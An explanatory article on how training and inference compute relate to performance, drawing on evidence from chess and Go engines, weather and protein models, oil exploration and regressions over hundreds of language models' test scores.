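# How computing power relates to performance on human tasks and economically useful work

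## What computing power and useful work mean, and how each is measured

Researchers in computer science, economics and artificial intelligence (AI) forecasting study how much better machines do a task with more computing power, and whether gains on tests carry over to paid work. They are interested partly because the supply of computing power has grown fairly steadily for decades. If performance followed it closely, they could predict something about future machines from the hardware trend alone.

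*Effect of marginal hardware on artificial general intelligence* (2017), a short page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, considers a general AI program that runs on a quantity of hardware *h* and reaches some measurable performance *p*. It asks how *p* changes when roughly the same program runs on more hardware, though programs seldom stay the same as hardware grows. "More hardware" can mean faster chips, cheaper chips or more total computation, and "performance" can mean anything from a test score to a rise in a country's output.

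### Compute

In the AI field, compute means an amount of calculation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A FLOP is one step of arithmetic, such as an addition or a multiplication, on numbers that a computer stores as a fixed number of digits with an exponent. The European Commission's *Article 3*, a page of the European Union's AI Act, gives the unit a legal definition because the EU uses training compute to help decide which models fall under its rules. Slaughter and May's *Long-awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* reports that the Commission concedes compute is an "imperfect proxy for generality and capabilities".

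FLOP measures an amount of computation and is easy to confuse with FLOPS, floating-point operations *per second*, which measures a rate. *Compute and Energy Consumption Trends in Deep Learning Inference* (2021) notes that many papers use the two terms interchangeably. It also notes that chip makers count a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, while computer vision papers count it as one. Published figures for the same computation can therefore differ by a factor of two even when both are correct.

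Developers often don't disclose how much compute they used to train a model, so outsiders estimate it. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (2022) describes two methods, one of which counts the operations in the model. Training on an example involves a forward pass, which computes the model's output, and a backward pass, which calculates how to adjust the model's internal numbers. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so total training compute is about three times the compute of one forward pass, multiplied by the number of examples and by the number of times the model goes through them.

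The other method starts from the hardware. For example, 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days at full speed. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, and engineers call the share of peak speed that the model's own calculations use "model FLOPs utilization" (*CCL-Bench 1.0*, 2026). At 40% utilization, the same chips would perform about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP. EU guidelines accept either method if the estimate is within 30%, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*. That error is small when the models being compared differ by factors of ten or a thousand. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates that the largest known training run, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It also finds that the training compute of frontier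 models (the most capable at a given date) has grown about fivefold a year since 2020.

### Training compute and inference compute

These figures describe training compute, the computation used once to build a model. Inference compute is the computation used each time someone runs the finished model. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and development and serving its products. The research half includes many experiments as well as the final training runs, so a released model's training compute understates the compute used to develop it.

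Training compute and inference compute can partly replace each other. A smaller model that does more calculation per answer can match a larger one that does less. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, relies on earlier work by Villalobos and Atkinson, in which most single techniques can shift the balance by no more than a factor of 10 to 100 at the same performance. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (2025) assumes the simplest version of this tradeoff, in which doubling training compute and halving inference compute leaves performance unchanged. Under that assumption, extra inference compute has the same diminishing returns as extra training compute, though the paper allows that inference compute may differ in kind. Reporting a test score with only the training compute can mislead, since two models with equal training compute may have used very different amounts of compute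 on each answer.

### Faster chips and cheaper calculation

A chip's speed and the price of a calculation on it are separate measures. According to Epoch AI's *Chip performance per dollar*, Nvidia's GB300 is roughly 200 times as fast as its P100, which launched in 2016, and costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did at launch, after inflation. A dollar therefore buys about 37 times as much calculation. Across all AI chips sold since 2023, calculation per dollar has grown by about 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. It was nearly flat until mid-2024, then rose much faster as buyers moved to a new generation of chips. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, and the gain on a given piece of work can be quite different.

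A program that takes the same steps on a chip twice as fast gives the same answer in half the time. The AI developer Anthropic offers separate settings for how fast a model runs and how much it calculates. According to Anthropic's *Fast mode*, customers can pay more to receive text from the same model up to 2.5 times as quickly, with no change in what the model can do. Anthropic's *Effort* describes a setting that changes how much text the model produces while it reasons, uses tools and replies, and so how much it calculates. The company reports better results at higher effort settings, but warns that the top setting adds considerable cost for a small gain on most work and leads to overthinking on some tasks. These are a seller's descriptions of its own product, without measurements.

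So hardware improves quality only when someone uses the saving for more calculation, such as a larger training run, more experiments, or more steps per answer. Developers have done this. Lee (2025) observes in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that larger data centres let developers increase both the size and the number of their training runs. The distinction between speed and quality is somewhat less clear when there is a deadline. If an answer is worthless after an hour, a faster chip improves quality by fitting more calculation into that hour.

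### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

Both chips and programs improve over time. Improvements in method or data that give the same performance for less compute are called algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) measures this progress by how much the compute needed for a fixed level of capability falls, and by how much capability rises at a fixed amount of compute.

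Researchers combine hardware and algorithmic progress in one measure called effective compute, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms. Suppose a developer trains a model with 10^24 FLOP. A year later, better methods reach the same score with 2.5 × 10^23 FLOP, a quarter as much, so the efficiency gain is 4. If the developer then trains a new model with 5 × 10^24 FLOP, its effective compute is 4 × 5 × 10^24, or 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Matching the new model with the old methods would have taken 20 times the first model's compute, because the developer used 5 times as much compute and the new methods were 4 times as efficient.

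Real numbers are much less certain than the example suggests. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) estimates that effective compute grows more than tenfold a year from the main stage of training alone. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives estimates of yearly algorithmic progress ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold. Its author's best guess is about tenfold, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between 2-fold and 50-fold, and he suspects that better training data accounts for much of the progress.

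The multiplication itself is also questionable, because the gain may depend on how much compute a developer uses. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) attributes 88% of the gain it measures (on a logarithmic scale) to two changes whose benefit grows with scale: the switch to the Transformer, the network design behind present language models, and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. In the paper's experiments, as Epoch AI recounts them, a modern Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. An earlier estimate had put the total gain between 2012 and 2023 at 22,000-fold, but at small scales Gundlach and colleagues could account for less than 100-fold. Their figures for large models are extrapolated across five orders of magnitude, so the size of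 the effect is uncertain. If they are broadly right, part of what looks like progress in method comes from spending more on compute, and the "4" in the example would be different for a smaller developer.

*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price users pay for a given level of test performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. This drop reflects the combined effect of better chips, better methods and market forces.

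### From a test question to national output

In comparisons of machines with people, useful work means output that someone would pay for. This definition leaves out the unpaid care and housework that families do, and it includes some things that buyers want but other people deplore. Its advantage is that buyers outside the laboratory judge the work and can reject it.

Most measurements of AI fall well short of that standard. Gains on test questions may not fully carry over to real tasks, and more can be lost at each further step, to jobs, firms and a nation's output.

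The lowest rung is the best documented. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. According to OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified*, a model receives a description of a fault and the code before the repair, and it passes if its change makes a set of hidden automatic tests succeed. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the research organisation METR, examines whether the projects would accept code that passes. Four maintainers, the people who decide what enters a project's code, reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing who had written them. About half of the changes that passed the tests would have failed this review, even after adjusting for the reviewers' inconsistency. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes that the same projects had previously accepted.

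The models had one attempt and no feedback, which a human contributor would normally get, and the newest of them dates from 2025. METR does not claim that the gap is a fixed limit on ability. Tests can also err in the other direction by being so strict that they reject valid work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes this fault, but METR found it in only 1 of the 27 problems it checked. On balance, scores on this test probably overstated the models' output of usable code by roughly a factor of two.

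Speeding up some of a worker's tasks raises her total output by less, partly because her other tasks still take as long as before. If a machine instantly and correctly does the tasks that fill half of her day, she can at most double her output. If checking the machine's work takes a fifth of the time saved, the gain drops from 100% to about 67%. Jobs also include things that no test question covers, such as finding out what a client wants or taking responsibility for a mistake.

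A firm may not turn its workers' gains into more output. An architects' office that draws plans twice as fast will not complete twice as many buildings if permits and construction limit how many can be finished. National output can change even less than the firm's output, or in a different way, because the firm's extra sales may come from its rivals, and people whose work a machine has taken over add to output elsewhere only once they find other work. National accounts can also distort the picture because they value goods at their prices, so a service that becomes nearly free can shrink in the statistics while people use far more of it.

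### Three shapes of relation

Even when compute and performance are both measured well, "performance rises with compute" can describe very different relationships. Suppose a machine scores 10 points with 1 unit of compute and 20 points with 10 units, on a scale with no upper limit. Three common formulas fit both results exactly.

| Units of compute | Straight line | Power law | Equal gains for each tenfold increase |
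|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 100 | 120 | 40 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 1,120 | 80 | 40 |

On a straight line, each extra unit of compute adds the same number of points (here about 1.1). Under a power law, each tenfold increase in compute *multiplies* the score by the same factor (here 2), and the formula is 10 × C^0.30, where C is compute. Researchers usually fit a power law to language models, but they measure an error that falls as compute grows. In the last column, each tenfold increase *adds* the same number of points (here 10), and the formula is 10 + 10 × log₁₀ C. The three columns agree over the observed range, but after two more tenfold increases the highest score is 28 times the lowest. None of these patterns can hold indefinitely on a test with a maximum score of 100%, because scores must level off.

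The shape of the curve also depends on how performance is measured. AI Impacts gives a hypothetical case in which each doubling of hardware adds twenty IQ points, the flattest of the three shapes. But a machine twenty points above the smartest living person might solve scientific problems that have defeated thousands of researchers, so the same gains could look explosive when measured in discoveries. The reverse can also happen, when a steep rise in test scores adds little that anyone would buy.

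Three questions therefore apply to every case, whether the machine plays chess or drafts contracts. The first is whether compute predicts performance. Newer systems tend to have more compute, better data and better methods all at once, so a correlation is weak evidence of compute's effect unless someone has varied compute alone or separated the causes statistically. The second is which tasks lag. Average performance can rise smoothly while some tasks barely improve, and those tasks may limit performance on the whole job. The third is whether the relation can be used to forecast performance. This requires compute to keep growing as expected and the fitted relation to hold beyond the range of the data. The forecaster also needs a target level of performance, which some have taken from estimates of the human brain's computing power and others from the tasks that make up paid work.

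## Chess, Go, weather forecasts, protein folding and oil exploration

Some of the longest records of compute and performance come from programs much older than language models. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) gathers such records for chess, Go, temperature forecasting, protein folding (predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its chemical sequence) and oil exploration. Chess and Go programs can be compared with human experts, and people pay for work in the other three fields.

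For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power, so the slope is the gain from ten times as much compute. They also calculated R², the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for. R² ranges from 0, when compute does not help predict performance, to 1, when every data point lies on the line.

| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Gain from ten times the compute | R² | Yearly growth in compute |
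|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 242 points | 0.88 | 38% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 246 points | 0.49 | 95% |
| Weather, 3 days ahead | Temperature error | 22 | 0.33 °F less | 0.94 | 51% |
| Weather, 7 days ahead | Temperature error | 18 | 0.30 °F less | 0.73 | 51% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real shape, 0 to 100 | 5 | 6.7 points | 0.87 | 145% |
| Oil (BP only) | Share of exploratory wells that succeed | 33 | 43 percentage points | 0.85 | 70% |

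The R² column shows Thompson and colleagues' headline finding, that compute explains 49% to 94% of the improvement. Their other main finding is that steady gains needed exponentially more compute. For example, reducing the error of a three-day forecast by one degree Fahrenheit takes three tenfold increases in compute, or a thousand times as much. At 51% growth a year, that takes about 17 years. Falling chip prices made much of this growth affordable in the past, and they worry that further gains will become unaffordable if prices stop falling.

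How these programs work helps explain the pattern. A chess program searches through possible moves and replies. If each player has 10 options per turn, each extra move it looks ahead multiplies the work by ten, so looking four moves ahead means checking 10,000 positions and looking six ahead means checking a million. A physics-based weather model divides the atmosphere into boxes, and halving the boxes' length, width and height takes eight times the calculation.

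The exact shape of the curve is less certain. Thompson and colleagues also fitted power laws to the same data, and these fit about as well, with an R² of 0.80 for chess, 0.63 for Go and 0.92 for three-day forecasts. Under the power law, ten times the compute cuts the three-day error by about 8%. Both formulas imply steeply diminishing returns, but the straight line can't hold forever in weather forecasting, because about nine more tenfold increases in compute would bring the error from 3.0 °F in 2017 to zero.

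### What a chess rating measures

The Elo rating used in chess and Go is itself a logarithmic scale. The gap between two players' ratings predicts their average score, with a draw counting as half a win. A player who is D points ahead has an expected score of 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)). Equivalently, if each player has a strength S, the first player's expected score is S₁ / (S₁ + S₂), and a player's rating is 400 × log₁₀ S plus a constant.

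As Neumann and Gros (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, a rating that rises by equal amounts for each tenfold increase in some resource is equivalent to a strength that follows a power law. In the chess data, 242 points per tenfold increase means that strength grows as C^0.605, where C is compute, so ten times the compute multiplies strength by about four. Suppose a program starts out exactly as strong as a human opponent, who doesn't improve:

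| Compute | Program's rating lead | Program's strength relative to the human | Program's expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 50% |
| 10 | 242 | 4 | 80% |
| 100 | 484 | 16 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 726 | 65 | 98.5% |
| 10,000 | 968 | 263 | 99.6% |

The last tenfold increase in compute adds only about one percentage point to the program's score against the human, yet the program would still score 80% against its previous version. Progress looks steady in ratings, very rapid in strength and nearly complete in games against people. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) describes this pattern more generally for bounded and unbounded measures. The finding that chess needs exponentially more compute for linear gains therefore depends partly on the choice of scale. The same objection doesn't apply to temperature forecasts, because a degree of error is meaningful in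 itself.

### Compute and methods rose together

A high R² doesn't separate the effect of compute from that of better methods. In chess, compute grew tenfold about every seven years. If faster machines added 121 Elo points in each of those periods and better programming added another 121, a regression on compute alone would show a gain of 242 points per tenfold increase in compute, with an R² near 1. Thompson and colleagues partly allow for this by describing compute's contribution as including the method changes needed to use it. Their measure of compute in chess, positions examined per second, also partly reflects programming, because more efficient code examines more positions on the same machine.

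They cite engineering tests to defend a causal reading. The US weather agency, the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), can let a calculation run for two hours instead of the usual one-hour limit and see whether the forecast improves. It uses such results when applying for funding for new computers. Owners have also spent hundreds of millions of dollars on larger systems, which they probably wouldn't do if the extra computing power didn't help. These are good reasons to think that compute has some effect, but they don't establish that it accounts for 88% of the gain in chess or 94% in forecasting.

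An appendix to the paper applies a stricter test, comparing the change in performance from one observation to the next with the change in compute. Two quantities that merely rise over the same period will usually fail it. The Go result held up fairly well, with a tenfold increase in compute still associated with a gain of 209 Elo points, although R² fell to 0.24. In chess the gain dropped from 242 points to 93, with a standard error of 55, and R² dropped from 0.88 to 0.03. In weather forecasting only the three-day forecasts still showed a clear relation. Thompson and colleagues note that programmers may need time to exploit a new machine, so its benefits can arrive too late for this test to detect. Measurement noise also affects changes more than levels. The results are compatible with a large effect of compute, but they give little support to the original percentages.

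The oil result is particularly fragile. Thompson and colleagues meant to study four companies, but they dropped ExxonMobil and Total for lack of data and Chevron because its records looked unreliable. For BP, they estimate that ten times the compute raised the success rate by 43 percentage points, while at a fixed level of compute the rate fell by 14 points a year as companies used up the easy sites. BP's compute grew about 200,000-fold between 1999 and 2020. Taken literally, the estimates mean that compute raised the success rate by about 230 points and harder drilling lowered it by about 290, though a success rate can't change by more than 100. Because compute rose almost steadily over time, the data can hardly separate the two effects, and the estimated gain from ten times the compute falls to 22 points in the stricter test.

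Experiments that deliberately vary compute are better evidence. Neumann and Gros used the same learning method, AlphaZero, to train programs of different sizes to play Connect Four and Pentago. Playing strength rose as a power of both network size and training compute. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) extends the work to Oware and checkers and reports power laws that hold over all or part of the range. So more compute improves play when the method stays the same, at least in these simpler games.

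### New programs on old machines, and old programs on new ones

Chess allows a more direct comparison of machines and methods, because old programs still run. In *Measuring hardware overhang* (2020), hippke, a contributor to the online forum LessWrong, gradually reduced the calculation per move available to Stockfish 8, a leading program from 2016, and matched each level to an old computer. With the compute of an ordinary 1994 desktop, Stockfish 8 reached the rating of Garry Kasparov, the world champion who lost to IBM's Deep Blue supercomputer in 1997. The test only simulated old machines, and may have given the program more memory than they had, but the overall gap in compute, 100- to 1,000-fold, is too large for such errors to account for.

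In *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021), hippke ran the opposite experiment, putting an old program on a new machine. Rebel 6, a strong program of the 1990s, played 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 on the same modern processor, with 18 draws and no wins. The result implies a rating of about 2,689 for Rebel, compared with 2,415 on a 1994 computer and 3,630 for Stockfish 13. So roughly 200 times the compute closed 274 points, or 23%, of a 1,215-point gap. The gain is uncertain by about 63 points because there were so few draws. In a separate test, Stockfish played evenly with Rebel when Stockfish had 0.026 seconds per move and Rebel had 21 seconds.

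Methods don't necessarily account for the other 77%, because the split depends on whether the program or the machine is upgraded first. Stockfish 8 rated about 2,850 on a 1994 machine and about 3,400 on a modern one, so hardware added 550 points, twice what it added for Rebel. If Stockfish 8 first replaces Rebel on the old machine and the machine is then upgraded, hardware accounts for about 56% of the total gain. The calculation is rough because the ratings come from different lists and the tests used different versions of Stockfish, but the difference between 23% and 56% is large.

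Paul Christiano, an AI researcher, had anticipated the problem in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?* (2021). He divides progress into better software, bigger computers, and software better suited to bigger computers. A program written for slow machines runs into diminishing returns on a fast one. In a comment on the post, hippke estimates that doubling a program's compute adds about 300 Elo points when it has very little, and about 30 after ten doublings. Thompson and colleagues drew their straight line through a historical series of chess programs, each designed for the machines of its time. No single program follows that line, and it would have flattened if programmers had stopped adapting their software to faster machines.

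The two ways of splitting the gain should differ less over shorter periods, because less adaptation takes place. hippke also compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times the compute to match the newer one. Processors at a similar price had become 8 times as fast, which was enough to close 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list used. These were fast games of 30 seconds or less, and slower games might give a different result.

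Other estimates also put the contribution of hardware well below 88%. *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013) found that gains from better methods were 50% to 100% as large as gains from hardware, which gives hardware between half and two-thirds of the total. The six fields included chess and Go, and Grace suspected that methods had improved fastest in the fields with good records. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) describes a similar comparison for SAT solvers, programs that search for a way to satisfy a set of logical conditions. Solvers from 2019 on 1999-era machines did about as well as solvers from the early 2000s on 2019 machines.

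Methods can also improve suddenly. In 2020, Stockfish added a small neural network for judging positions, and *Estimating Idea Production* (2024) shows a jump in its efficiency at that point. The paper treats 100 Elo points as equivalent to about a doubling of compute. In Go, a comment on Christiano's post cites KataGo, a program built around a neural network. It holds a strong amateur rank on a single processor core with almost no looking ahead. According to the commenter, older programs couldn't reach that rank on large clusters of computers. But training such a network would have been impractical on the machines of twenty years ago. Much of the compute had moved from playing to training, which a record of the hardware used in each match wouldn't include.

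### Learned models of proteins and weather

Protein folding has gone through the same change. Thompson and colleagues read about 200 papers from an international prediction contest and found usable compute figures for only five programs. Two of the five are AlphaFold 1 and AlphaFold 2, neural networks that Google DeepMind trained on known protein structures. The compute figure for AlphaFold 1 is an estimate based on a different program. Because the method changed across the five programs, a line fitted to them can't separate the effect of compute from the effect of the new method.

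The same paper reports an experiment that changed only the amount of compute. The team behind Rosetta@home, an older program that runs on tens of thousands of volunteers' computers, kept its method fixed and calculated more candidate shapes for each protein. Thompson and colleagues describe the gain from ten times the compute as 3% to 8%, but their regression table gives 0.003 to 0.008 on a scale from 0 to 1, which is 0.3 to 0.8 points out of 100. The gain was smallest, 0.3 points, for the hardest proteins, those with no known relative to copy from. The line fitted through all five programs rises by 6.7 points for the same increase in compute, about twenty times that gain. Trying more shapes is only one way to use compute, and AlphaFold needed a great deal of it for training, but without the new method the extra calculation would have achieved very little.

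In weather forecasting, neural networks have reduced the compute needed for each forecast. In December 2025 NOAA began running AIGFS, a neural network based on Google DeepMind's GraphCast, alongside its physics-based model, GFS. GFS solves equations for the movement of air and heat, whereas AIGFS has learned from past weather how one state of the atmosphere leads to the next. insideHPC's *NOAA Deploys AI-Driven Global Weather Models* (2025) reports that AIGFS produces a 16-day forecast in about 40 minutes, using 0.3% of the computing resources that GFS uses. On the trend line that Thompson and colleagues fitted, a cut that large in computing power would add about 0.8 °F to the error of a three-day forecast.

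According to NOAA (2025), AIGFS generally forecasts better than GFS. It predicts the paths of tropical storms significantly better five to six days ahead, but their strength somewhat worse. AIGFS also uses a coarser grid, with points about 28 kilometres apart at the equator, compared with 13 kilometres for GFS. By the eightfold rule for physics models, that difference alone could account for a factor of about ten in the saving. The saving is smaller for the set of 31 slightly different AI forecasts that NOAA runs to show the range of possible weather. According to WeatherNation's *NOAA Deploys New Generation Of AI-Driven Global Weather Models*, this set uses 9% of the computing resources of its physics-based equivalent, for comparable skill.

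The physics models remain in use. NOAA (2026) describes AIGFS as a complement to GFS and notes that AI models make different kinds of errors. insideHPC reports that in early tests, a combined set of AI and physics forecasts consistently beat either kind alone. CBS News points out that the savings also exclude the computing used for training. Some of that computing went into producing the training data. NOAA's *Change Log* lists ERA5 as one of AIGFS's training targets. European forecasters made ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather, by combining observations with a physics model. AIGFS can forecast with little computing partly because weather centres had already spent decades running physics models, and each new forecast still starts from an estimate of current conditions that NOAA makes with the help of its physics model.

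## Test scores of 809 language models

Chess programs and weather models offer few data points, and their machines and methods improved together. Language models make it easier to separate the two, because developers released hundreds of them within a few years and ran them on the same tests. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) covers 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. Thompson also led the study of chess, weather and oil. A model at the 95th percentile of training compute used 1,321 times as much as one at the 5th, which allowed comparisons between large and small models of the same age, often from the same developer.

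Their main measure is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, with scores adjusted so that random guessing earns zero. Most of the results come from a public leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They estimated training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (the model's adjustable internal numbers) by the number of training tokens (the pieces of text it learned from), and then by six. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each token, counting both the forward and backward passes.

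### Why scores follow an S-curve

During training, a language model learns to predict the next token. Its loss, or average prediction error, falls as a power law in training compute. Fogelson and colleagues show how this can produce an S-shaped curve of test scores. Leaving aside the part of the loss that no model can remove, they write

L = A × C^(−α),

where L is loss, C is compute, and A and α are constants. The chance of producing one correct token is about e^(−L). If an answer needs T correct tokens in a row, and each is an independent draw, the chance of getting the whole answer right is

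accuracy = e^(−L × T) = e^(−A × T × C^(−α)).

When errors are rare, the error rate is roughly L × T, so halving the error rate requires halving the loss. That takes 2^(1/α) times the compute, which Fogelson and colleagues estimate is about 90 times under a widely used scaling law from 2022. By this formula, if a model answers 5% of questions correctly, successive 90-fold increases in compute would raise its score to 22%, 47%, 69%, 83% and 91%. The gains are largest in the middle, even though the loss halves every time. Going from 99% to 99.9% correct would take about three million times the compute.

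Real scores show the lower bend of this curve. *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute* (Denain) reports that on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than chance, and some did worse because they failed to follow the question format. Above that level, scores rose by about 12 percentage points with each tenfold increase in compute. On MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, the gain was about 17 points, though the trend was much noisier.

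The derivation explains the shape of the curve better than its pace, because tokens in an answer aren't independent and a model that works through a problem in writing can sometimes correct an early mistake. The 90-fold figure therefore applies to an idealised test-taker, and it can be compared with the scores of the 809 real models.

### How the regression divides the credit

To turn the S-curve into a straight line, Mertens and colleagues converted each score to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the score divided by its shortfall from 100%. A score of 50% has log-odds of 0, 73% has 1 and 88% has 2. They then fitted

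log-odds = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀ C + date effect + developer effect + remainder.

The date effect captures methods that spread through the whole field, and the developer effect captures what one company consistently does better than others. The remainder covers everything else, including specialisation, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) and luck. With date and developer held fixed, ten times the compute would raise a score of 50% to about 69%, and a score of 90% to about 95%.

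Compute, date and developer are correlated, so the share of the variation attributed to each depends on the order in which they are added to the regression. A Shapley decomposition averages each variable's contribution over every possible order. Suppose compute alone explained 40% of the variation, developer alone 30%, and the two together 50%. Compute would add 40 percentage points if it were added first and 20 if second, for an average of 30. Developer would add 30 if first and 10 if second, for an average of 20.

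Across all 809 models, compute explains only 32% of the variation in performance. Among the 122 models from ten major developers, it explains 45%. Developer effects account for 14% to 34%, depending on the sample, and date effects for 3% to 10%. Between 32% and 47% remains unexplained.

The makeup of the sample probably lowers compute's share. Many entries on the leaderboard are fine-tuned versions of the same models, with 770 entries tracing back to 211 base models. Mertens and colleagues generally assigned a fine-tuned version the training data of its base model, so they recorded almost the same compute for variants of the same base model, and compute can't explain the differences in those variants' scores.

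### The best models and the most efficient ones

The study's best-known figure, that compute explains 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a separate calculation. Mertens and colleagues attribute 77% of performance to compute for the top-scoring model of the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, and 88% for that of the last, OpenAI's GPT-4.5. These shares depend on the baseline chosen for compute, because a logarithm has no natural zero. The differences between models are easier to interpret. The table gives them in log-odds for this pair and for two of the smallest models that scored at least 15%.

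| | Best model: Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 | Small model: Google's Flan UL2 to Nvidia's Minitron 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 30.2% to 84.6% | 16.6% to 18.0% |
| Training compute | About 5,000 times as much | One-fiftieth as much |
| Effect of compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
| Effect of shared methods | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Effect of developer's own methods | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Effect specific to the model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
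| Total change | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, the increase in compute alone would have produced a larger improvement than the one observed. The negative entry means that GPT-4.5 was less efficient for an OpenAI model than Llama 2 70B was for a Meta model. In the small-model comparison, better methods made up for a 50-fold cut in compute, and about half the gain came from developers' own techniques. When Mertens and colleagues included smaller developers, the compute needed to reach 15% fell about 8,000-fold.

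Companies differ widely in how efficiently they use compute. DeepSeek appears to be 2.3 times as efficient as small developers, and Microsoft 60.5 times. Even among models from the same developer, those at the 10th percentile of efficiency need 41 times as much compute as those at the 90th to reach the same performance. The gap is 186-fold on MATH Level 5, which Mertens and colleagues take as a sign that some developers aimed their training at mathematics.

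Some of the efficiency of small models comes from larger ones. In distillation, a small model learns from the outputs of a large one, but the compute used to train the large model isn't counted in the small model's total. Epoch AI notes this for Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, which learned from Gemini 1.5 Pro. So a developer may need a large training run before it can produce a model that appears to have taken little compute to train.

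### How reliable the compute figures are

The frontier result depends on how much compute GPT-4.5 used, which OpenAI hasn't published. Mertens and colleagues relied on estimates from the website LifeArchitect.ai for large closed models, and put GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. That is eight times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest training run Epoch knows of. If GPT-4.5 used only as much compute as Grok 4, the effect of compute drops from 2.9 to about 2.2 points, which is still most of the 2.5-point gain.

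The slope matters more. The frontier calculation uses 0.79, the average increase in log-odds from ten times the compute across all 809 models. When Mertens and colleagues split the major developers' models into halves by compute, the slope was 1.10 in the half with less compute and 0.47 in the half with more. With a slope of 0.47, compute accounts for about two-thirds of the improvement from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5, or about half if GPT-4.5 also used no more compute than Grok 4. The 0.47 estimate is uncertain because it is based on 61 models.

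Halving the odds of a wrong answer takes about 8 times the compute at the average slope and about 30 times at the slope for large models. Both are well below the 90-fold increase from the idealised calculation, so real scores have improved faster with compute than that calculation implies.

As a check, Mertens and colleagues repeated their analysis without the LifeArchitect estimates. The best remaining model is DeepSeek-V3, which scores 73.2%. The rise from Llama 2 70B is about 1.8 in log-odds (their table lists 2.5, which matches neither the scores nor the sum of the parts), and they attribute 1.5 of it to compute. But their compute figure for DeepSeek-V3, about 6 × 10^25 FLOP, is almost certainly too high. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025) cites DeepSeek's report that training took 2.79 million hours on Nvidia's H800 chips. Even at the roughly 10^15 FLOP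 per second that the better H100 can reach, that comes to 10^25 FLOP, and lower-precision arithmetic could perhaps double it.

This is probably because the formula counted all of the model's parameters. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture of experts, which uses only a small part of the network for each token, and Epoch AI counts only the active parameters in such models. Meta's Llama 3.1-405B used 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and 30.84 million hours on H100s. Scaling that down to DeepSeek-V3's reported chip-hours gives about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP. With that figure and the average slope, compute explains only about 0.5 of the 1.8-point rise, a little over a quarter. Some outsiders doubt DeepSeek's reported hours, and correcting every mixture-of-experts model would also change the slope. Still, the check doesn't confirm the 80% to 90% figure. Compute was probably the largest single cause of GPT-4.5's high score, while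 DeepSeek-V3's score seems to be due much more to its methods.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index and the pace of better methods

Any single test is useful only for a while. Weak models all score near zero, and after a few years the strong ones all score near the maximum. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many tests on one scale. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, by researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, explains the method. Each model has a capability, and each test has a difficulty and a slope. The expected score is

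score = σ(slope × (capability − difficulty)),

where σ is an S-shaped function running from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty scores 50%. Models that took both an easy test and a hard one link the two, so the index can compare models that never took the same test.

The original fit used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests. It included no release dates or compute figures, yet capability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute. Epoch AI sets the published scale, which has no maximum, so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150.

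The effect of compute is clearest among models built with the same recipe in different sizes. The Llama 2 models with 7 billion and 70 billion parameters differ about tenfold in training compute, and they score 98 and 114 in Epoch AI's table. The smallest and largest Llama 3.1 models differ about 50-fold and score 115 and 129, a gain of about 8 points per tenfold increase. The margins of error are wide, but the newer and larger family again gains less from each tenfold increase in compute.

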